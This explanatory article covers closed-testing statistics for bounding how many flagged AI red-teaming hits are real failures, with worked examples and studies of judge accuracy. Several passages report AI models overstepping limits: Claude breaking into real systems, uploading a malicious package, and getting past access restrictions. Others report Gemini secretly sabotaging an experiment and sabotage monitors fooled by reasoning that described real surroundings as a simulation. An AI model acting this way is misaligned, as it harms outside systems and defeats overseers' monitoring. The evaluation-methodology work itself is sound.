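# Lower bounds on the number of real failures among flagged AI evaluation hits: what closed testing can certify

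## What is being counted when an evaluation flags thousands of failures?

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can find its faults before other people do. People used to write the prompts by hand, but much of the process is now automated. One model writes the prompts, the model under test answers them, and another model grades the answers. A run can end with thousands of outputs flagged as possible failures, and many of the flags are wrong. Anyone reporting the result needs to know how many of the flagged outputs are real failures, usually with counts for particular groups, such as failures that involve deception.

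Closed testing, a statistical method introduced in 1976 for experiments with several hypotheses, can answer part of that question. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed that it also gives a lower bound on the number of correct findings in any group of hypotheses, even one chosen after seeing the results. Applied to AI evaluation, it would produce a statement such as "at least 40 of these 100 outputs are real failures, with 95% confidence".

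### How the list comes about

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, follows the usual steps. A researcher writes seed instructions in plain language, for instance to test whether a model will use blackmail to preserve its goals. An auditor model turns each instruction into a simulated situation with invented users and tools, and holds a long conversation with the target model, adjusting to what the target does. A judge model then scores every transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy, and people review the most concerning transcripts. The pilot ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. Anthropic has since used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on.

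Other systems search harder for failures. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's report on its own models, describes a loop that starts from prompts human evaluators have found. A dedicated model writes variations on them, and the variations that draw a prohibited response become the examples for the next round. Later hits are therefore based on earlier ones. In *Value Probes* (2026), an auditor explores many branches of a conversation, a judge scores every branch from 0 to 100, and the highest score is the metric. Taking the highest of many scores favours branches where the target behaved worst, but also branches the judge scored too high.

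A flagged hit is a prompt and its output, or a transcript, that receives a high enough score from such a process, and m is the number of flagged hits. Reading them all is often impractical. *AutoRed* (2025), a system for generating adversarial prompts, produced 7,000 instances, and its developers judged manual assessment too expensive. They relied on a guard model, a classifier for unsafe content, after comparing its verdicts with those of three experts on random samples of 200. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those in a second pass, which found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

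*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge's verdict from the correct one. The judge is a function J that returns 1 or 0 for a response to a prompt, and a second function, s, gives the verdict that correct application of the success criteria would produce. A team can compute J for every output but seldom has s, which is what it wants to count. The two can differ even in obvious cases. The paper mentions a judge that counted some responses as successful attacks although they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. All m flagged hits have J = 1, because that is how they were flagged, but the team doesn't know how many have s = 1.

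### Three meanings of "real"

Counting real failures also requires a standard for confirming them, and three are in use. Each has its own null hypothesis, the statement that a test is used to refute, but for a flagged hit it is always some version of "this is a false alarm".

Under the strictest reading of the record, a hit is real if the recorded output breaks the rule. The null hypothesis is that this particular output does not. The output is fixed, so the only doubt is how to read it and what the rule covers, and better behavior in re-runs would not make the hit a false alarm. For example, in one of the four incidents in Anthropic's search, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

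A team may care more about what will happen the next time the prompt is used. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one try and a refusal on the next. Here the null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate on this prompt is at most some stated value, say 10%. The choice of value matters because a search that samples often enough will turn up hits even on prompts where the model hardly ever fails. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if the model fails on 1% of tries, there is a 98% chance of at least one failure in 392 tries, which is the number one published attack used for each prompt.

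A count of real failures doesn't establish how often a model fails. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, with the model acting as a research agent that has reason to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. If the judge classified that one run correctly, it is a real failure. But it doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 fails more than 10% of the time, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 10% would fail at least once in 88% of such batches. A single recorded outcome can also understate how often a model would fail. Another of Anthropic's four incidents ended with the model calling off its attack when it realised the target was real, but when researchers re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it carried on attacking in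 most of the continuations.

The broadest claim is that a general pattern holds across many prompts. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, separate failure modes, which are patterns, from failure cases, which are single examples. One of their sample null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. Many confirmed examples do not refute such a hypothesis, because they were found by searching for them. A test needs fresh prompts drawn from the whole population the pattern is about. OpenAI uses AI judges to review conversations at scale and then clusters the results into common themes. Each theme is a candidate pattern that still needs its own test.

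The bounds discussed here mostly count recorded outputs or prompts. Either choice gives each entry on the list exactly one null hypothesis, which closed testing requires. The choice has to come before the count, because a list with 300 recorded outputs that are real failures might contain only 40 prompts that fail more than a tenth of the time.

### Measuring evidence and error

A p-value is a number that has probability at most u of being u or less, for any level u, when the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a flagged prompt fails at most 10% of the time, and a team runs the prompt 20 more times and sees six failures. If the failure rate were exactly 10%, the probability of six or more failures would be 0.011, which is the p-value.

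An e-value measures the same evidence on a different scale. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values count against the null. Madras and colleagues explain it as the money a gambler would hold after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis. For the flagged prompt, one such bet triples the gambler's money after each failure and multiplies it by 7/9 after each acceptable answer. At a 10% failure rate the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at lower rates the gambler loses money on average. Six failures in 20 independent re-runs turn the dollar into 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴, or about 21.6 dollars. Under the null hypothesis an e-value reaches 20 at most one time in 20, so this result rejects the null at the 5% level.

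The remaining terms describe whole lists of hits. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of hits in a single report that are false alarms. If a team reports 40 hits as real and ten are false alarms, the FDP is 25%, though the team does not know this. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure. If a procedure produces a report with no false alarms nine times in ten, and a report of only false alarms the tenth time, its FDR is 10%. A low FDR therefore does not guarantee that any particular report has a low FDP.

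Familywise error, the probability that a report contains even one false alarm, is a stricter criterion. With 1,000 flagged prompts, a simple way to hold it to 5% is to require a p-value of at most 0.00005 for each prompt. In the example with 20 re-runs, a prompt would then need ten failures, compared with five for a single test at the 5% level. Many prompts that really do fail too often would not meet this threshold.

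Items are exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Two hundred hits drawn from a list in random order are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. In Amazon's loop, a third-round prompt exists only because a second-round prompt worked, so the prompts are not obviously exchangeable. Only some statistical guarantees require exchangeability.

### The guarantee

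Let S be any set of flagged hits, and let d(S) be a whole number that the team computes from its evidence. The goal is

$$P\big(\text{number of real failures in } S \ge d(S), \text{ for all } S\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where α is the tolerated risk of error, often 5%. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use the symbol d for this bound. Blanchard, Neuvial and Roquain (2017), in *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control*, state the same guarantee in their own notation and stress the position of the words "for all", which stand inside the probability.

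A list of only 20 hits has more than a million subsets. If each subset had its own separate 95% bound, tens of thousands of those bounds could be wrong in a single data set, and a team looking for striking results would tend to pick them. Because "for all" is inside the probability statement, all the bounds are correct together with probability at least 95%. The team can then try many groupings and report whichever it likes. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, it can even choose by the bound itself, for example by taking the largest set in which at least half the hits are certified.

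To allow this freedom, Goeman and Solari require a finite list of hypotheses that the researcher can write down in advance. For an evaluation, this means freezing the list of flagged hits before collecting the evidence that will confirm them. The formula also doesn't guarantee a large d(S). Setting d(S) = 0 for every set satisfies it, so a method's value depends on how far above zero it can raise d(S) with evidence that is practical to collect.

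### Why an overall precision figure is not enough

Evaluation reports more often give a single precision figure, the share of flagged hits that are real. Suppose there are 1,000 flagged hits, 50 in each of 20 categories, and a sound audit puts precision at 70%. The team looks through the results, decides that self-preservation is the worst category, and reports only that one, claiming 35 real failures because 70% of 50 is 35. The audit doesn't support that claim, because the full list contains about 300 false alarms, enough to fill six categories completely. Self-preservation may look bad because the judge often wrongly flags responses on that subject.

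Measuring precision separately in each category does not solve the problem if the team chooses which category to report after seeing the results. Suppose half the hits are real in every category, and reviewers check ten random hits from each. Any one category will show eight or more real failures out of ten about 4% of the time. Among 20 categories, the chance that at least one does is slightly better than even. A team that reports its worst category will therefore often report a precision of 80% or more when the true figure is 50%. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the same effect with 1,000 measurements of pure noise. In a chosen subset of 55, five points look like significant findings, but they are only the five largest of the thousand.

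Controlling the FDR does not help here either. A procedure can confirm 95 blatant failures and five false alarms and stay within a 5% limit. If the five false alarms make up one category and the team reports only that category, every hit in the report is false. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) makes the same point about genetics, where researchers commonly take an FDR-controlled list of genes and keep only those with large effects. The FDR guarantee does not carry over to the shortened list, but simultaneous bounds remain valid for it.

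Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that controlling an error rate simultaneously over a collection of sets is equivalent to controlling it for whichever set a user picks from the collection, by any rule, after seeing all the data. They also build FDR methods that offer such a collection, so bounds on the FDP are no longer the only methods that let users choose after seeing the data. Users of these FDR methods must still pick a set from the collection, whereas d(S) gives a bound for every subset. If d(S) is 12 for the 50 self-preservation hits, the team can report "at least 12", which is much lower than 35 but comes with a guarantee that holds however the team chose that category.

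The bound applies only to hits on the list. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents. The automated search used to assemble those transcripts had missed some, including the one containing the fourth incident, so even a perfect review of every hit from the first scan would have left the count at three. A low bound also doesn't show that a model is safe, even for the hits on the list. Closed testing gives no upper bound on the number of real failures, so d(S) = 0 is compatible with every hit in S being real.

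## How often do flagged hits turn out to be false alarms?

A correct lower bound can't exceed the number of real failures on the list, so a list made up mostly of false alarms can only support a low bound. In the studies below, which compared automated judges' verdicts with human labels, between 6% and 78% of the flags were false alarms. Much of that range comes from the mix of outputs the judges graded rather than from the judges.

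### A list made up mostly of false alarms

The 78% figure comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and tried five attack methods on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They graded every output with StrongREJECT, a model trained to score responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1. People then labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5, because most attack attempts fail and labelling the failed ones would have used up the budget.

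The labellers used a five-point scale, from outright refusal at 1 to full compliance at 5, and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

Of the 6,642 flagged outputs, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so about 22% of the flags were right. The paper swaps the two percentages, reporting 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts fit its description of the scores, in which the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5. Levels 3 to 5 can then hold at most three fifths of the total, which is less than 78%.

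The labelling standard favoured the judge because it counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when the instructions it gave were wrong or unworkable. A team that counted only responses with usable content would have found more false alarms.

Still, the 22% precision figure doesn't carry over to other evaluations. It describes one judge at one threshold, on models much smaller than today's frontier systems. It is also an average over an uneven mix of outputs. The researchers guaranteed only 105 labelled outputs for each combination of attack and model, while the average was 332, and some of the 100 requests produced many more flags than others. The same judge would have had a different precision if the attacks had contributed in different proportions.

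### Asking more judges

A second judge may not reliably identify the false alarms among flagged outputs. Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, and many of the results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, was right on 45% of the outputs that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests, and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Even on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, chosen after the results were known, average accuracy was only 70%.

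Changing the threshold for flagging an output did not help much either. In pairs of one harmful and one harmless output from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge gave the harmful one the higher score between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These cases were hard to grade because StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless output in the subset, and the subset excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easier. The figures therefore understate accuracy on outputs in general. But a team confirming a list of flagged hits faces the same difficulty, because its list also contains only outputs that one judge has already flagged.

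Agreement among several judges was not a reliable sign of correctness. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong, which suggests that the judges share many of their mistakes.

Matching verdicts from several judges are much weaker evidence than they look if the judges share mistakes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs. All three will flag a given harmless output one time in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they always make the same mistakes.

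### Why precision differs so much between studies

The HarmBench classifier looks far more dependable in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Gao ran it on 596 outputs from the set HarmBench's developers built to validate it, and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three people. Its precision was 83.5%, and its recall, the share of real failures it flagged, was 97.4%. These rates correspond to 270 harmful outputs and 315 flags, of which 52 were wrong.

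The outputs explain much of the contrast. Gao's set includes outputs that no judge had flagged beforehand, and 45% of it is harmful. The share of real failures among the graded outputs has a direct effect on precision. Let π be that share, t the judge's recall, and f the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on a random sample of 270 responses and found a precision of 94.4%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with two sets of human labels. One set had 330 responses, none of them refusals, and only 73 were successful jailbreaks. On that set, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but 30 of its 85 flags were wrong, a precision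 of 64.7%.

| Judge | Outputs with human labels | Real failures among them (π) | Harmless outputs wrongly flagged (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 13% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier, in Gao | 596 | 45% | 16% | 84% |
| JailbreakBench judge, in Mu | 330 | 22% | 12% | 65% |

The values of π and f in the table follow from the published results. All three judges wrongly flag 12% to 16% of harmless outputs, but the share of false alarms among their flags rises from 6% to 35% as real failures become rarer. If 5% of the outputs in Gao's study had been harmful and the classifier's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 24%, close to the 22% in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

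For the same reason, flags become less trustworthy as models become safer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated evaluator against 600 human-labelled responses from recent frontier models. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. At these error rates, 79% of flags would be correct if 10% of responses were real failures, but only 25% would be correct if 1% were.

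A judge can also have high precision but find few of the real failures. Gao asked three small general-purpose models to grade the same 596 outputs. Their precision was between 81% and 94%, but they flagged only 18, 50 and 216 outputs, compared with the classifier's 315. The model with 18 flags found 16 of the 270 harmful outputs, so even a perfect check of its flags could certify at most 16 real failures. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and better wording might have raised these numbers.

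### Changing only the judge

Developers often summarise a red-teaming run by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Erez, Hofman and colleagues tested how much this number depends on the judge in *When Scanners Lie* (2026). They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, an open-source tool that scans models for vulnerabilities, against three models and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They graded each response twice, once with Garak's own detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and once with the language model Grok-4.1.

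The two gradings differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. Disagreement doesn't show which verdict is wrong, so the researchers used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference for the 22 categories. Garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time, though the detectors did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. The researchers estimate that the choice of evaluator can raise or lower a category's success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

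The reference, GPT-5.2, was not perfect either. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted an attack as successful and the researcher had not. These were mostly borderline cases, such as responses that decoded only part of an encoded message.

Some disagreements arise because judges use different standards. According to Mu, the judge JailbreakRadar can accept an incomplete or fictionalised answer as a successful jailbreak, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete one. A half-finished answer could therefore be a real failure by one standard and a false alarm by the other, even if both judges apply their standards correctly.

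### What repeated sampling does to a list

Automated searches often try the same request many times. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested, makes small random changes to the characters in a request and samples a new response each time, up to 10,000 times per request. Evaluations usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any response.

Even a very accurate judge will produce false alarms under these conditions. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, and its mistakes are independent. If the model gives 1,000 harmless responses to a request, the probability of at least one false flag is

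$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A model that never failed would then have an attack success rate of about 63%. With 10,000 tries per request, the rate would be almost 100%. The evaluator that Timm and colleagues checked wrongly flagged 2.3% of responses, so 43 tries would be enough to reach 63%.

Repeated sampling also lowers the precision of the list. Suppose the model fails half the time on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80, and the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. With one try per request, the team can expect about ten flagged hits and a precision of 99%. If it instead tries each request 1,000 times and keeps the first flagged response to each, it can expect about 71 hits. About 51 of those will be false alarms, so precision falls to 28%. Most of the added hits come from requests on which the model never fails.

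Schwinn and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the methods they tested, but it came last when they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision for that method. The corrected rates are estimates and don't guarantee a minimum number of real failures, but they show that judge errors can change the ranking of attacks as well as the totals. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic said it trusted comparisons between experimental conditions more than absolute rates from a single automated grader, because it could not check every verdict by hand. That is reasonable when the grader makes similar mistakes in each condition, which the judge did not do in the Best-of-N comparison.

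Attacks can exploit the judge more directly by using its score to guide the search. One method in the study adjusts the text it adds to a prompt to raise the judge's score for the response. Across several attacks, human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the search went on. People labelled only flagged outputs, so these ratings cannot show whether the search made flags more common, but they give no sign that flags from late in a search are more trustworthy than early ones.

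Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. How much this helps depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of the harmless responses to 1% of the requests, and makes no false flags on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but now only those requests produce false flags, about 100 each in 1,000 tries. Requiring five flags, or even 50, would not remove them from the list.

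### A search through 481 million transcripts

The studies with human labels cover at most a few thousand outputs. Anthropic's September 2026 search for cases of Claude breaking into real systems was much larger, covering 481 million transcripts. These included all those from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and transcripts from many other evaluations and training environments. The first stage sent 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. That review ended with the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs.

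The judge's precision would be the share of confirmed break-ins among the transcripts that Claude flagged as break-ins in the second stage. Seven runs out of 9.2 million, or about one in 1.3 million, does not measure this, because the first stage selected transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and many evaluations use the internet legitimately.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but four cases are too few to learn much about what it missed. A search that independently misses each incident with 25% probability would still find all four 32% of the time.

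The smaller review in July missed the fourth incident because its automated search for transcripts was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began that review on 23 July and had identified the other three incidents, comprising six runs, by the next day. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The missed incident dated from January, before the other three. No judge had read its transcript, so it was missing from the list rather than misclassified.

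Judges also miss failures in transcripts they do read. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitors accepted that description.

The result of the September review also depends on how severe a case had to be to count. Anthropic said it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several less severe kinds of case. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to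 reach data that required a token or a fee. A count using the September standard would exclude these cases, however thorough the search.

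## How does closed testing give a lower bound for every subset at once?

Once a team has decided what counts as a real failure and frozen its list of m flagged hits, it collects evidence about each hit, usually a p-value. Closed testing combines these p-values to test groups of hits as well as single hits, and the group results make it possible to put a lower bound on the number of real failures.

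### Testing groups of hits

The intersection hypothesis of a group is that every hit in it is a false alarm. Rejecting it means concluding that the group contains at least one real failure, without identifying which hit it is. A local test is a test of one intersection hypothesis that wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. A list of m hits has 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty groups, and closed testing needs a local test for each. A test "rejects a group" when it rejects the group's intersection hypothesis.

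So many tests at the 5% level would normally produce many false conclusions. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel addressed this in 1976 with the closure rule, under which closed testing rejects a group only if the local tests reject that group and every larger group on the list that contains it. Suppose hit A has a small p-value, but the local test does not reject the group of A, C and D. Closed testing then does not reject A, because the evidence is still compatible with all three being false alarms.

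Statisticians mostly used the rule to confirm single hypotheses. If it rejected a group but none of the group's members, they had little use for the result, and Goeman and Solari note that from this point of view such a rejection is wasted. Their own contribution was to use these rejections for counting. If closed testing does not reject some subset of S, every hit in that subset could be a false alarm. The size of the largest such subset is therefore the highest number of false alarms that S could plausibly contain, and subtracting it from the size of S gives the lower bound:

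$$d(S) = |S| - \max\{|I| : I \subseteq S,\ \text{closed testing does not reject } I\}.$$

Here |S| is the number of hits in S. The empty set counts as never rejected, so d(S) can be as high as |S|.

### Why one valid test is enough

The proof starts with the set T of all false alarms on the list. The team doesn't know which hits belong to T, but the intersection hypothesis of T is true by definition, so the local test rejects T with probability at most α. Suppose it does not reject T.

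For any set S, the false alarms in S form a subset of T. Closed testing could reject that subset only if the local test also rejected T, which it did not. The largest subset of S that closed testing leaves unrejected therefore contains at least as many hits as there are false alarms in S, so d(S) is at most the number of real failures in S.

The argument relies on the same event for every S, and that event has probability at least 1 − α. All the bounds are therefore simultaneously correct, with at least that probability, without dividing α among the 2ᵐ − 1 tests. If the list contains no false alarms, T is empty and no bound can be too high. If the local test rejects T, which happens at most 5% of the time when α is 0.05, many of the bounds may be wrong at once.

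Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that the proof needs only the test of T to be valid. T could be any group, so in practice a team needs a valid test for every group. Even so, the assumptions are weaker than they might seem, because they concern only the p-values of false alarms. The p-values of real failures can depend in any way on one another and on those of the false alarms.

The team must also choose its local tests before it sees the p-values. If it tried several kinds of test and kept whichever gave the highest bound, its chance of wrongly rejecting T could exceed α.

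### Four hits by hand

The Simes test, published in 1986, is a common local test. For a group of n hits, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/n, the second smallest with 2α/n, and so on up to the largest with α. It rejects the group if any p-value is at or below its limit. The test is valid if the p-values of the false alarms are independent, and also under some forms of positive dependence.

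Suppose a list has four hits, A, B, C and D, with p-values 0.02, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, and α is 0.05. There are 15 groups to test.

| Group | Simes limits | Local test rejects? | Closed testing rejects? | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| ABC, ABD | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| ACD, BCD | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | No | No | 0 |
| AB | 0.025, 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
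| AC, AD, BC, BD | 0.025, 0.05 | Yes | No | 0 |
| CD | 0.025, 0.05 | No | No | 0 |
| A, B | 0.05 | Yes | No | 0 |
| C, D | 0.05 | No | No | 0 |

A's own local test easily rejects it. But the group ACD has p-values of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, all above their limits, so closed testing does not reject A. The group BCD likewise prevents closed testing from rejecting B.

By contrast, closed testing rejects the pair AB, because the second p-value of 0.02 is below the second limit in every larger group that contains both hits (ABC, ABD and ABCD). The pair's largest unrejected subsets are the single hits A and B, so d is 2 − 1 = 1. At least one of the two is therefore a real failure, although we can't tell which from the evidence. For the whole list, the largest unrejected groups are ACD and BCD, so d is 4 − 3 = 1.

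Another formula gives the same bounds without mentioning the closure rule. Genovese and Wasserman (2004), in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control*, had constructed a confidence envelope for the FDP, meaning a band that holds for a whole range of p-value cut-offs at once. In 2006 they published a more general bound, which can be written as

$$d(S) = \min\{|S \setminus K| : \text{the local test does not reject } K\},$$

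where S∖K is the set of hits in S that are not in K. Hemerik gives a short proof that the two formulas always agree.

This version treats each group K as a candidate for the full set of false alarms. The local tests rule out some candidates, and the bound is the smallest number of real failures in S under any candidate that remains. In the example, six remain: no false alarms, C alone, D alone, CD, ACD and BCD. One includes A and another includes B, but none includes both, so at least one of the two is a real failure in every case.

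### The cost of a longer list

If D had not been on the list, closed testing would have confirmed both A and B, because the local test rejects every group formed from A, B and C that contains A or B. Including D, which has the weakest evidence of the four, adds the groups ACD and BCD and lowers the bound for the pair A and B from 2 to 1. In general, extra hits add larger groups that the local tests must also reject, so they can lower the bounds for the original hits but never raise them.

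A team cannot avoid this by dropping D after seeing the p-value of 0.6, but it can keep its list short from the start, for example by including only the categories of failure it would act on.

Goeman and Solari measured this cost in data on 22 men, using ten body measurements to explain body mass. A standard variable-selection algorithm picked four of the measurements. Closed testing over all ten showed that at least one of the four was truly relevant. If the researchers had fixed the same four in advance and tested only those, the bound would have been two. Ordinary p-values made all four look relevant, with each under 0.05, because they ignored the selection.

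### From 2ᵐ tests to one formula

Testing 15 groups by hand is easy, but 30 hits form more than a billion groups, and the number of groups for 1,000 hits has 302 digits. Goeman and Solari put the practical limit for testing every group at around 20 to 30 hypotheses. For the Simes test, Goeman and colleagues published a shortcut in 2017 that gives exactly the same bounds without testing every group.

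The shortcut first finds h, the size of the largest group that the Simes test does not reject. Among groups of the same size, the one with the largest p-values is the hardest to reject, so the shortcut only needs to test the group of the i largest p-values for each size i. The Simes test rejects every group with more than h members, so h is an upper bound on the number of false alarms on the whole list, and m − h is the lower bound on the number of real failures.

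Goeman and colleagues then prove that closed testing rejects a group exactly when, for some whole number u, at least u of its hits satisfy h·pᵢ ≤ uα. This is the Simes test again, with h in place of the group's own size. Suppose n of the hits in S satisfy the condition for a particular u. An unrejected subset can contain at most u − 1 of them, so it has to leave out at least n − u + 1. Every value of u sets a requirement of this kind, and leaving out the hits with the smallest p-values meets all of them at once. The bound is therefore the largest of these requirements:

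$$d(S) = \max_{1 \le u \le |S|} \Big(1 - u + \big|\{i \in S : h\,p_i \le u\alpha\}\big|\Big).$$

In the four-hit example, the Simes test rejects the whole list but not BCD, so h = 3. A and B each have h·pᵢ = 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. With u = 1, the limit is 0.05, so neither hit qualifies and the formula gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With u = 2, the limit is 0.10, so both qualify and the formula gives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The bound for the pair is the larger value, 1, as before. For A alone, u can only be 1, so the bound is 0.

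A computer can find h in roughly the time it takes to sort the p-values. Each bound then takes time proportional to the size of its set, so a team can check thousands of groupings. The *hommel* package for the statistical language R does these calculations.

The gain from testing groups is easier to see on a longer list. Suppose a team re-runs each of 1,000 flagged prompts 20 times, again testing whether the model fails more than 10% of the time. The model fails eight times on each of 200 prompts, which gives each a p-value of about 0.0004. It fails at most four times on each of the other 800, so their p-values are all above 0.13. None of the prompts meets the familywise threshold of 0.00005.

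The Simes test does not reject the 800 weaker prompts together with six of the stronger ones, but it does with seven, so h is 806. For each of the 200 stronger prompts, h·pᵢ is about 0.335, which is between 6 × 0.05 and 7 × 0.05. Taking u = 7 gives d = 1 − 7 + 200 = 194. If the test's assumptions hold, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 194 of the 200 prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, although it cannot confirm any particular one.

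The bound is weaker for smaller groups because it allows for up to six false alarms in whichever group is chosen. Any 50 of these 200 prompts include at least 44 real failures, and any ten include at least four, but the bound for any six is zero. This makes little difference to a large category, but a rare one with five or six hits might get no guarantee, even if every hit in it is real.

Hemerik reports a similar pattern in a data set on riboflavin production with 4,088 p-values. Closed testing with the Simes test confirmed 54 findings individually. It also showed at least 104 findings in total, and at least 90 among the 100 smallest p-values. In a second data set, on property sales, the group tests added nothing to the individual results.

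Goeman and colleagues showed that, with independent p-values and enough evidence in the list as a whole, the share of hits that closed testing can confirm individually shrinks towards zero as the list grows. But for any tolerated share of false alarms, there is still a set whose bound keeps false alarms within that share and whose size grows in proportion to the list.

### Choosing the local test

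The choice of local test determines how much of the evidence in a group is combined. The Bonferroni test rejects a group of n hits only if its smallest p-value is at most α/n. It is valid under any kind of dependence, but it ignores every other p-value. In the four-hit example, the smallest p-value, 0.02, is above 0.05/4, so the test does not reject the whole list, and every bound is zero.

Hemerik proves that with Bonferroni tests, d(S) is the number of hits in S that Holm's method confirms. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. A team using Bonferroni tests therefore can't learn that a group contains a real failure without also learning which hit it is.

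Fisher's test pools evidence across p-values much more. It adds up −2 log p over the group and rejects if the sum is large enough, but it requires the false alarms' p-values to be independent. Goeman and Solari apply it to four p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. The Simes test cannot reject any group of these, because its limits never exceed 0.05, but Fisher's test shows that at least two of the first three findings are real.

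Goeman and Solari also reanalyse 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. Neither the Simes test nor the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the FDR, detects any real side effects. Closed testing with Fisher's test shows that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which they call disputable for these data.

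Fisher's test can also miss evidence that the other tests detect. Suppose one hit has a p-value of 0.0001 and 99 others have p-values of 0.5. The Simes and Bonferroni tests both confirm the strong hit, because 0.0001 is below 0.05/100. Fisher's test does not, because the 99 unremarkable p-values outweigh the strong one. The sum is about 156, far below the 234 needed to reject the whole list, so every bound is zero. Fisher's test is therefore better suited to lists where many hits have moderate evidence, and the Bonferroni test to lists where a few hits have very strong evidence.

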